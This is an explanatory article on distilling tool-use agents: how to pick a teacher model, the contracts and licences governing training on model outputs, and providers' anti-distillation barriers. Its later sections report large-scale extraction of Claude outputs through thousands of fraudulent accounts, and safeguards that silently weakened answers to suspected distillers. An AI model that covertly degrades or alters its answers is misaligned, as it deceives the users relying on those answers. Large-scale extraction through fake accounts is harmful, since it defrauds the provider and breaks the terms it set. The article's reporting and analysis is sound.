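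In the most useful experiment, the researchers told Opus to inspect the environment and relevant files thoroughly before changing anything, then had it produce new trajectories for the 8,100 tasks. Its TOR rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the 32B student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%. This closed about four fifths of the gap to DeepSeek. Opus also solved 95.4% of the full task set, up from 88.7%. The instruction probably added turns as well as observations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects, but it does show that much of Opus's weakness as a teacher came from its default way of working.

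*AutoMaster* (2026) supports the idea that instructions can improve a teacher. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 20.22% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when the teacher had written skills to follow, compared with 17.60% when the training data was selected from the teacher's unguided attempts. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, selection did better, at 45.77% against 43.78%.

Yang, Tao and colleagues also trained students on 2,500 trajectories in which DeepSeek had failed the task. The 32B student scored 16.1%, slightly higher than when it was trained on 8,100 successful Opus trajectories. It had no correct solutions to copy, so it must have gained something from how DeepSeek worked on the tasks. The 8B student scored 3.5%, below the 5.6% it reached with the Opus trajectories. Adding failed trajectories to successful ones may still do harm. Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *CLI-Universe*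 that a 32B student scored 33.4% when trained on 6,000 successful trajectories, but 28.2% when trained on all 10,000 attempts.

### Hidden reasoning, familiarity and the harness

The worst teacher in each study was a closed model, and providers of closed models mostly withhold the full reasoning. Both studies used Terminus-2, a harness that prompts the model for a short analysis and plan with each set of commands, so the students saw some explanation. But a strong model could work out most of a solution in its hidden reasoning, then write a few commands for reasons a small student can't infer from the visible text. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert argues that data without the teacher's reasoning tokens are very hard to train on. He says the builders of leading open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest models,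 and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that people wouldn't expect.

Neither command-line study tests this explanation separately. That would require training two students on the same teacher's data, one with the teacher's reasoning and one without. Opus's new instructions led to an improvement without any access to its private reasoning, which suggests that hidden reasoning isn't the whole problem.

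In mathematics, a teacher's own score was also a weak guide to how well its students did. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested 11 open-weight teachers with five students, using 5,000 problems and visible reasoning throughout. The rank correlation between a teacher's score and its student's averaged only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Qwen-3-235B-Thinking scored 91.2 and brought the student Qwen-2.5-7B to 45.0, while the much smaller Qwen-3-8B scored 82.5 and brought it to 52.0. Choosing a weak solver is no safer, since Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was the second-worst solver and the worst teacher for all five students.

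Students may learn best from a teacher whose writing resembles their own. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "small model learnability gap", in which a capable teacher's reasoning is too long, complex or different in style for a small student to absorb. Terminal-Lego's results don't fit the simplest version of this idea. DeepSeek's trajectories were the longest and the hardest to predict. The 32B student's final training loss on them was 0.183, against 0.063 to 0.070 on the other teachers' trajectories. Qwen3.5-Plus is from the same model family as the students, but it was only the third-best teacher for the larger student.

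Yang, Lai and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. Text that a student would have written anyway teaches it little, and text that is completely foreign to it is hard to learn from. Their Rank-Surprisal Ratio (RSR) looks for something in between:

$$\mathrm{RSR}(x) = \frac{\sum_k \min(\mathrm{rank}_k,\, 100)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})}.$$

The numerator of RSR uses each token's rank in the student's list of likely next tokens, capped at 100. The denominator is the sum of the tokens' surprisal, the same quantity as the SFT loss. A lower RSR is better. For example, a token that the student ranks second with a probability of 0.1 has a ratio of 2/2.3, or about 0.9. A token ranked first with a probability of 0.9 has a ratio of 9.5, and one ranked 500th with a probability of 0.0001 has a ratio of 100/9.2, or about 10.9, because of the cap. The score therefore favours tokens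 that the student ranks highly but gives a fairly low probability.

Across the five students, RSR had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with training results, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone. Yang, Lai and colleagues tested it mainly on mathematics and not on tool calls, so it is promising but not yet proven for screening trajectories.

The last explanation is the harness. Companies often develop a model together with their own agent software, and GPT-5.3-Codex or Opus might behave differently in the tools their developers built for them. Both studies used Terminus-2, which keeps differences between harnesses out of the comparison, but neither shows whether the same teachers would do best in another harness. *Hermes* (2026) adds some evidence from a different setup, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 performed worse than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 but was a much better teacher. Sonnet is also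 closed, so hidden reasoning remains a possible cause.

Visible checking has the best direct support of the four explanations, because researchers varied it while keeping the teacher and tasks the same. The maths study shows that strong solvers can teach poorly even when their reasoning is visible. Harness fit is still untested.

### When a stronger teacher helps

*CyberForge* (2026), which trains agents to repair security flaws in software, is the clearest recent evidence for using a stronger teacher. At every student size, students that learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini beat students that learned from their own trajectories by 2.4 to 6.7 points on the PatchEval benchmark. GPT-5.4-mini is a closed model whose full reasoning isn't available, so a teacher can be useful without it. However, the paper compared a stronger model only with the student itself, so the result is little help in choosing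 among several strong models.

*A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) reports that the stronger of two candidate teachers consistently taught better when teacher and student were versions of the same model. The teacher used more of the model's parts for each token than the student did. The student was trained with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the attempts and the teacher scores them token by token. This setup removes most of the style mismatch that can spoil ordinary training on a teacher's text, which may be why the stronger teacher taught better.

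The choice between good teachers sometimes matters little. Hua and colleagues collected 6,000 trajectories each from Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same tasks. The 32B students trained on them scored 33.4% and 31.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a difference of two tasks. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes a method for building bug-fixing trajectories in which the teacher is given extra information. The method improved students with either GLM-5 or the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher, and the gains differed by at most 0.2 points.

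### Mixing teachers

If no single teacher is clearly best, a builder could combine several. Results so far are mixed and depend on whether reinforcement learning (RL) follows the supervised training.

There is little sign that mixing teachers helps when the student gets only supervised training. In *Hermes*, the full trajectories of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Sonnet 5 together produced the best student. When the mixture had only as many tokens as one teacher's set, it did about as well as DeepSeek's data alone, so most of the benefit probably came from more data. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) found that mixing teachers' reasoning lowered scores compared with the best single teacher, possibly because their styles conflicted.

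RL can reverse the ranking of single-teacher and multi-teacher data. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) compared a single-teacher set with a multi-teacher one on two telecommunications benchmarks. After supervised training, the single-teacher model led by 72.0 to 68.0 on one and by 59.0 to 42.0 on the other. After 100 steps of RL, the multi-teacher model led by 75.0 to 65.2 and by 75.0 to 72.9. The two sets also differed in example design, so the number of teachers may not be the only cause.

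*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) provides a cleaner test. It varied the number of teachers from one to five, held the number of trajectories constant and gave every student the same RL afterwards. Several teachers did better than one in all 32 comparisons when the student had a single attempt at each problem. But adding more teachers did not always help, as the average was 30.36% with two and 21.48% with five. Each condition had only one training run, and the problems were reasoning exercises, not tool use.

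### Running a pilot

Because a teacher's own benchmark score is a poor guide, the safest way to choose is to run a small pilot that trains the same student on data from several teachers. The choice of tasks should come first, since it can matter as much as the choice of teacher. Yang, Tao and colleagues compared two sources of tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher for both. Training on 15,000 Terminal-Lego trajectories gave a score of 24.3%, while equally large samples of NVIDIA's terminal data gave between 17.2% and 19.9%. That gap is about as wide as the one between their best and worst teachers.

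A reasonable shortlist is three to five teachers from different families, including at least one mid-sized open-weight model. Each attempts the same tasks in the harness the finished student will use. If that is too many teachers to train on, 200 trajectories from each are enough to calculate an RSR. With samples of that size, Yang, Lai and colleagues picked the best of six teachers for three of five students, and a good one for the other two.

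Comparing teachers doesn't require large training sets. In Terminal-Lego, the four teachers ranked in the same order whether the 32B student was trained on 1,700 error-free trajectories per teacher or the full 8,100. The best and worst teachers were also the same for the 8B student, so a smaller model from the same family can probably stand in for an expensive one. A student from another family is a riskier substitute. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was among the best maths teachers for LLaMA-3.1-8B but only middling for Qwen-2.5-7B.

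Two comparisons are useful for choosing a teacher. The first uses only tasks that every teacher solved and shows which teacher's way of working the student learns from best. The second gives each teacher the same budget and keeps all its usable output, so the result reflects both the teacher's price and its ability to solve harder tasks. If a strong model does badly in the first comparison, Opus's results suggest testing it again with instructions to inspect files before changing them.

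Differences of two or three points on a test of 89 tasks are too small to decide between teachers. Repeating the training with different random seeds and adding a second benchmark would help, especially since the order of Raoof and colleagues' top teachers differed between benchmarks. If the final recipe includes RL, the pilot should include a short RL stage, since the ranking in *TelecomGPT-R1* reversed at the RL stage.

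A builder may also need to revisit the choice of teacher as the student improves. *SWE-growth* (2026) selects tasks that the student sometimes solves and a teacher solves more often, and versions of the method that did not update this selection for the current student scored lower. A teacher that was well ahead at the start may later have little left to teach the student on the same tasks. Before running the pilot, a builder should check that each candidate's terms allow training on its outputs, because the winner is unusable without that permission.

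## Whether the teacher's outputs may be used: contracts, licences and copyright

Whether someone may train on a model's outputs depends on the provider's contract with its customer, the licence on the weights if they are public, and any copyright in the text. These can conflict. For example, a company can own the text a closed model wrote for it and still have agreed not to train on it. Someone else who downloads that text has made no such agreement, though they don't own the text.

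### What the providers' contracts forbid

Anyone who buys output from a closed model has to accept the provider's terms. The main documents for dataset builders are OpenAI's services agreement for businesses and developers, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and the enterprise version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models.

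| Provider | What the customer agrees not to do | Who owns the output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | The customer |
| Anthropic | Use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | The customer, but Anthropic transfers its own rights only if the customer keeps to the terms |
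| Google | "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" | Google does not claim it |
| SpaceXSI | Use output "to train any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems", unless the order form allows it | The customer |

The OpenAI clause comes from the May 2025 version, and OpenAI kept it in a 2026 version for US government buyers. Google's comes from a 2025 copy, but ConductAtlas' tracking page, *Gemini API Terms of Service*, still listed a ban on developing competing models in May 2026. Individuals have separate contracts. OpenAI's, the *Terms of Use* (2026), contains the same ban and forbids extracting output automatically, so a builder can't get around the business terms by running a script on the ChatGPT website.

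SpaceXSI's clause is the broadest because it doesn't mention competition. Read literally, it rules out training even a small in-house classifier unless the customer has negotiated an exception. OpenAI has two standing exceptions, but neither covers an open tool-use model. Customers may train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell the models, and they may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services.

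OpenAI's agreement doesn't define "compete". Suppose the shop from the first section trains a small model on closed-model trajectories and uses it only to answer questions about orders. The shop doesn't sell AI, but its model replaces a service that OpenAI would like to sell it. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* doesn't settle the matter either. Customers may train tools for summarising or extracting information, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation, and an order assistant is somewhere in between. The page also bars using outputs as "training targets". Taken literally, this would prohibit the sentiment classifiers that the page permits a few lines earlier, since these often learn to predict Claude's labels.

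The bans can also apply when the dataset contains none of the closed model's text. "Use Output to develop" is broad enough to cover grading trajectories or estimating task difficulty, as GPT-5-nano did for OpenThoughts-Agent. Switching to an open-weight teacher therefore doesn't always remove the contract problem.

### Whom the contracts bind

A contract normally binds only those who agree to it. All four providers' terms bind their customers, and some also restrict what customers may help or allow others to do. Anthropic bars customers from helping anyone else try to train a competing model. SpaceXSI customers promise not to let any third party train on their output. Someone who finds the data on a public website and has no account with the provider has made neither promise.

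The wording of the ban may not cover even a downloader who has an account. OpenAI defines output as the response to a customer's own input, and adds that responses generated for other users are not that customer's output. Anthropic and SpaceXSI use similar definitions. On this reading, a laboratory with an OpenAI account doesn't break the ban by training on trajectories that someone else generated, though OpenAI could argue for a broader reading. If the laboratory has an OpenAI model rewrite or grade the data, those responses are the laboratory's own output, so the ban would cover them.

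### What open-weight licences allow

A builder who runs an open-weight model on their own machines needs no service contract. The licence on the weights applies instead. Most of the open-weight teachers in the earlier sections have licences that do not restrict training on the model's outputs.

| Licence | Teachers that use it | What it means for a student model |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 | No condition on outputs; copies of the weights must include the licence notice |
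| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B, Mixtral-8x22B | No condition on outputs; copies must include notices and mark changed files; users receive a patent licence, which they lose if they bring certain patent suits |
| Modified MIT | Kimi-K2 | As MIT, but very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Llama community licence, version 3.1 onwards | Meta's Llama models | Training on outputs is allowed, but a published student must have a name that starts with "Llama" |

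The Kimi condition applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. It covers the model and "derivative works", but it is unclear whether that includes a student model trained on Kimi's text without using its weights. Few dataset users are large enough to exceed either threshold.

Meta's terms have changed more than the others. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred using outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta replaced that ban with the naming rule in Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. If a dataset card gives the teacher only as "Llama", without the version, readers can't tell whether the licence allowed the builder to make the dataset.

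The terms that apply to the same weights can also depend on how the builder gets access to them. A builder who rents access to GPT-OSS-120B from a hosting company has a contract with that company, which may add restrictions. The student's starting weights also have a licence. A permissive licence on a teacher does not guarantee that its developer had permission to use all of its training data, including any text from closed models.

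### Copyright in the text

OpenAI transfers all its rights in the output, "if any", to its customers. The contract includes "if any" because there may be no rights to transfer. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) explains that copyright protects original works by human authors, and that most copyright offices have refused to treat AI output as such a work. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court confirmed that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. If nobody holds copyright in a trajectory, copying it or training on it does not infringe copyright.

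Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author, however, so the court in that case did not have to decide how much human involvement would be enough for copyright. Someone who rewrites a model's answers, or shapes them through many rounds of detailed editing, has a better claim than someone who runs a script 20,000 times, which is closer to how most synthetic trajectories are made.

Karim also argues that distillation copies behaviour rather than text, and that copyright doesn't protect methods or functional processes. This reasonably describes what happens inside the student model, but the argument is weaker for an open dataset, because anyone who publishes or downloads one copies the text exactly. The case for free use of those copies depends mainly on the lack of a human author.

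A tool-use record can also contain human work. The task may come from a forum post, and a tool's reply may include a news article or source code with its own licence. The rights in that material remain with their owners after a model quotes it. A dataset's creator may also have copyright in an original selection or arrangement of records, even if the individual records have none. The European Union has a separate database right, which protects investment in collecting and checking data and doesn't require authorship.

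Someone who downloads a dataset and never agreed to the model provider's terms is in a fairly strong position on the model-written text, because the provider has no contract with them and probably no copyright to enforce. They still have to respect the rights of the people whose pages, code and questions are in the records.

### The dispute over enforceability

It is harder to say whether a provider could enforce the ban against its own customer. The best-known sceptics, Peter Henderson of Princeton and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that model weights and outputs are largely uncopyrightable, so a provider may have nothing to license. They also argue that such terms create something like copyright where none should exist.

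Henderson and Lemley base their argument against enforcing the terms as ordinary contracts on a doctrine called pre-emption. US copyright law is federal, while contract law belongs to the states, and federal law overrides state claims that amount to copyright claims. In 2024, for example, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that copied and sold public posts. The judge objected that X was trying to set up a private copyright system over posts its users had written. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less likely to enforce bans on competition than bans on harmful uses.

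*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) supports enforcing the provider's terms. ProCD sold telephone listings on discs under a licence that barred most buyers from using them commercially. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a disc and put the listings online. The appeals court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but still upheld the licence, because a contract restricts only the parties to it, whereas copyright restricts everyone. It added that the licence would not bind someone who found a disc in the street. The same reasoning would bind an API customer to the provider's terms, but not someone who only downloaded the model's outputs.

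Pre-emption is also only an American defence. OpenAI and Anthropic put customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK under Irish law. In a 2015 case about Ryanair's flight data, the EU's highest court held that a database's owner can restrict its use by contract even if neither copyright nor the database right protects it. A European customer therefore has a weaker defence than an American one, although the ban would have to satisfy competition law and other contract rules.

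The American sceptics are probably right that the ban is weaker than it looks. But ordinary business customers knowingly accept the terms in return for a service, and courts are most willing to enforce promises made this way. A builder who has accepted the terms should assume that they might be enforceable.

A small builder's likely financial loss is limited because Anthropic and OpenAI both cap damages. Anthropic's terms rule out claims for lost profits and set the cap at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so someone who spent $500 on trajectories would owe at most about that much for breaking the training ban. OpenAI's cap is similar but doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, and a customer who breaks the listed restrictions can also face claims for lost profits. Either company may close the account or seek an order to stop the use, and an order to withdraw a dataset could hurt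 a builder more than the damages.

The contracts also leave unclear how long the ban lasts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists it among the clauses that continue after the agreement ends. Anthropic's list also includes any provision that must survive to fulfil its purpose, which could well cover the ban. OpenAI's list has no such catch-all, so a former customer could argue that the ban ended with the agreement.

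### An Apache 2.0 dataset from a closed teacher

Suppose a developer publishes 20,000 customer-service trajectories under Apache 2.0. The developer wrote the tools and 200 sample tasks, and a closed model wrote everything else. The licence can only grant rights that the developer has, so it does not necessarily permit every use of the whole dataset.

The licence label gives the dataset's author no new rights. It gives other people permission to use the author's own code and tasks, and whatever rights the author holds in the rest. The author is still bound by the contract with the provider, and how badly the label conflicts with that contract depends on the provider. SpaceXSI's customers promise not to let others train on output, but an Apache label gives others that permission. With Anthropic, the conflict depends on whether publishing the data supports someone else's attempt to build a competing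 model, which would be hard to deny if the dataset's page recommends it for training general-purpose agents. OpenAI's clause leaves more room to argue that publication is allowed, particularly if the author trains no model and releases the data for testing.

A university group that downloads the dataset may copy, change and redistribute the parts the developer wrote if it keeps the notices. It probably needs no permission for the model-written text. Apache 2.0 disclaims any warranty of title or non-infringement, so the label doesn't guarantee that the developer was entitled to release the data. It also doesn't give permission to use a web page copied into a tool reply. If the group has never used the provider's service for the project, the provider has little basis for a claim against it.

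Apache 2.0 gives a company the same rights as an academic user, but the company has more to lose. It may depend on the teacher model's provider for other work, and its customers or investors may ask it to guarantee that its training data are lawful. It also faces greater legal risk if it paid or encouraged the developer to generate the trajectories, because many legal systems allow a claim against someone who knowingly causes another person to break a contract.

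The company could keep the tools and tasks and have an open-weight model produce new trajectories, which would remove the most obvious problem. The student might even improve, given how poorly the closed models did as teachers in the two command-line studies. But the closed model also wrote most of the tasks, so a careful buyer would want those replaced too.

### The providers' reasons

On its help page, Anthropic gives two reasons for its ban. The first is that models trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic can't monitor how people use them. The second is that customers who train competing models are using Anthropic's investment to do so.

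The commercial reason fits the rule better than the safety reason does. The rule bans a carefully tested open chatbot but allows a badly tested content filter, because only the chatbot competes with Anthropic. In Anthropic's defence, most of the uses it permits are narrow tools, which can usually do less harm without safeguards than a general-purpose model can. But the rule includes no test of how dangerous the new model is, as a ban aimed at danger would.

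McCabe (2026), in the law review article *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from the learning that builds up through training and feedback. This commercial consideration helps explain why providers are willing to give away the text. A customer who publishes one answer from Claude costs Anthropic very little, but a million answers in a training set could pass on part of what Anthropic spent heavily to develop.

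Critics reply that the providers built their own models from other people's work. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in defending training on public data as fair use while trying to stop others from doing the same, a remark quoted at the top of SpicyIP's 2025 commentary on their article. Many commenters made the same complaint, more rudely, when the help page was discussed on Hacker News, a technology forum, in August 2026. Several also asked how they could own an output if Anthropic decides what they may do with it.

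The two positions are less contradictory in law than they sound. Fair use is a defence against a copyright claim, while the providers' bans are contract terms that customers accept in exchange for a service. Most people whose writing ended up in training data had no agreement with an AI company. Someone can also own a thing and be bound by a promise about its use, as when a homeowner has agreed not to run a shop in the house. Anthropic, in turn, promises not to train on its business customers' inputs and outputs.

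The objection is stronger as a point about fairness. Many websites had terms against automated copying long before AI companies began collecting their pages, and a company that ignored those terms is poorly placed to complain when others ignore its own. OpenAI's contract for individuals is also lopsided, since it lets OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models unless they opt out, but bars them from using the replies to build a competing model.

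### The enforcement record

Providers have done very little to enforce these bans against people who build open datasets. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February 2026 that no action had been taken against any smaller model builder. He recalled that academics and open-model developers in the US had worried a great deal about the terms, but that this worry faded during 2024. Henderson and Lemley had also found some account suspensions, but no attempt by a model's creator to win money or a court order under such terms. ToolBench, which contains solutions written by GPT-3.5, has been in use since 2023.

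Some enforcement wouldn't appear in public records, because OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to private arbitration, and a builder who loses an account or receives a warning may never mention it. Still, a campaign against open datasets would be hard to hide, because popular collections would disappear from public sites. The lack of lawsuits so far doesn't amount to permission. Under OpenAI's terms for individuals, a delay in enforcing a provision doesn't waive the right to enforce it later.

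The terms can also deter people without any lawsuit, as Alpaca's research-only release showed. Henderson and Lemley oppose enforcing such provisions partly because they chill good-faith research. A university's lawyers may turn down a project over a clause that no court would uphold. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, consider reforms to AI contracts in general that would address this, including voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that use many unenforceable ones. Henderson and Lemley would have legislatures decide which uses of AI to restrict, but they concede that model creators would have fewer tools against harmful misuse without such terms.

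For now, providers are more likely to close the account of an open-dataset builder who breaks their terms than to sue. They have directed their public complaints at rival companies, which they accuse of collecting outputs on a far larger scale.

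## How frontier companies restrict distillation, and how much it matters

Frontier companies now use technical barriers as well as contract bans to prevent distillation, and the US government has begun to treat large-scale distillation as a threat to national security. Their main targets are Chinese developers of open-weight models, but some of the barriers also hinder people who build datasets within the rules. Distillation has probably helped Chinese models catch up, especially in tool use, though there isn't enough public evidence to tell by how much.

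### The accusations

Anthropic made the best-known accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and both targeted tool use and programming. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

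DeepSeek's total was much smaller, at just over 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic said DeepSeek had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning and act as the reward model for reinforcement learning by grading answers against a rubric.

Later accusations involved much higher numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic wrote to two US senators in June about Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, covers campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

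| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | When Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | April to June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
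| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | September 2026 |

An exchange is not the same as a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. A tool-use trajectory takes more than one exchange. The order record from the first section would probably need two, one before the lookup and one after. If MiniMax's tasks averaged 20 exchanges each, its 13 million exchanges would make 650,000 trajectories, fewer than half the number in Toucan.

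Outsiders can't check these figures because they come from Anthropic's own traffic records. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, and that other firms had seen some of the same activity. The accused companies have said very little in public. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, US agencies accused six companies in September, including five in the table above, and none responded to requests for comment.

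If the accusations are right, some open-weight teachers were themselves trained on a closed model's output. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Qwen3.5-Plus was one of the four teachers in Terminal-Lego. Anthropic's list doesn't include the older Qwen3-32B, which wrote part of Toucan and all the new records in UniToolCall.

### Barriers that honest builders also meet

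The oldest technical barrier is withholding the reasoning trace. Google once showed Gemini's traces, and researchers built early work on them, but the company soon hid them. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason. Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form. Anyone who needs the full trace has to use an open-weight teacher model.

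A second barrier is automatic detection. Anthropic looks for very large numbers of repetitive prompts on a few subjects, with content that would be valuable for training. Many legitimate projects fit that description. A university group that measures Claude's abilities on 8,000 command-line tasks sends the same instructions thousands of times, which looks like a small distillation campaign. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the groups most likely to publish open datasets.

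In June 2026, Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards at launch could weaken or alter answers to suspected distillation requests without telling the user. According to WinBuzzer, researchers objected that hidden changes could distort evaluations and spoil unrelated work. Lambert called the practice "appalling". Anthropic apologised within days and said it would instead visibly route flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its announcement described the safeguards as covering "frontier LLM development", so they could also affect people building training software who had no interest in copying Claude.

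Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Spread evenly, that is six requests in a run of 20,000, but the flags fell mostly on people doing advanced model development, so a dataset builder could have had many more requests affected. Without a notice, the builder would have labelled the weakened answers as Fable 5's, trained a student on them, and underrated Fable 5 in any comparison of teachers. With a visible notice, the builder can record which model answered and remove or relabel the Opus 4.8 records. However, Anthropic warned that visible safeguards may be easier to get around and may flag more innocent requests while the company adjusts them.

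The latest barrier affects conversations with several turns, including most tool use. The developer's software sends Claude's encrypted reasoning back to the API with each new message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API checks that the instructions, tools and messages before that reasoning are the same as when Claude produced it, and returns an error if they differ. Anthropic says that edits to earlier turns are common in illicit distillation but also have legitimate uses.

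The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

If a builder testing the order assistant adds `list_orders` to the original tool definitions after the first lookup, the next request fails. The builder can tell the API to drop Claude's earlier reasoning, but Claude may then produce many more tokens, which costs more. Anthropic also offers a separate way to add tools during a conversation. Harnesses that shorten long histories may need similar changes.

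Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also limit the use of a piece of reasoning to the account that created it and linked accounts. This makes published work harder to continue, because another laboratory could download a trajectory with its encrypted reasoning, but Claude would have to resume the task without that reasoning.

A builder who runs an open-weight teacher on their own machines avoids all these barriers. A builder who uses a closed teacher can limit the damage by including in each record the exact model name, any fallback notice and the unedited conversation.

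### What governments have done

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo in April 2026 about what he called "industrial-scale" copying of American models, mostly by actors in China. Kratsios promised more information-sharing with companies and said the government would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He also accepted that ordinary distillation is a legitimate part of AI development.

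The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). The bill then still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. In June, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, noted that existing export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

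In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions and be added to the Entity List, which restricts the American technology a foreign organisation can receive. In a joint advisory in September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting abilities from American models since late 2024. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that these campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. On Beijing's role, they said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

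The agencies also advised providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, but to inform legitimate researchers. Anthropic had apologised for something similar three months earlier. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to know. The exception for researchers helps only those the provider recognises, so it could easily miss an independent dataset builder with no university address.

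Sanctions would reach further. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes first putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. An executive order would then target their access to American cloud computing and the individuals involved. If the companies still didn't stop distilling, the US would block all dealings with them. According to the article, the later steps would fall most heavily on organisations that have built Chinese models into their work. Open tool-use data would be at risk, since Toucan and OpenThoughts-Agent depend on Kimi, Qwen and GLM. The first step might change little for dataset builders, though, because researchers have kept using Zhipu's GLM models as teachers since the US put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025.

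China rejects the accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called the September advisory a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

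Fudan University's article argues that the US applies a double standard. It points out that American researchers built Alpaca and Vicuna with outputs from OpenAI's models or users' conversations with them, and that Cursor, an American coding company, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor example is weak, because Moonshot published the weights of K2.5 for others to build on, while Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. Alpaca is a fairer comparison, although it was a small research project that didn't need thousands of fake accounts.

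### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Anthropic says Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on what they took from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

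Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens in the February campaigns, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The SFT data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion. He thought the campaigns' data could meaningfully improve a model but doubted that it was crucial, partly because another model's outputs are hard to fit into a training recipe and sometimes make the student worse. The estimate is very rough. An agent resends the earlier conversation with each call, so if the assumed length includes that history, the amount of new text is much smaller.

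Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to affect its next model. That was reasonable in February, but the September figures have made his view outdated. At the rate Anthropic reported for July, DeepSeek would have reached 150,000 exchanges in less than five hours.

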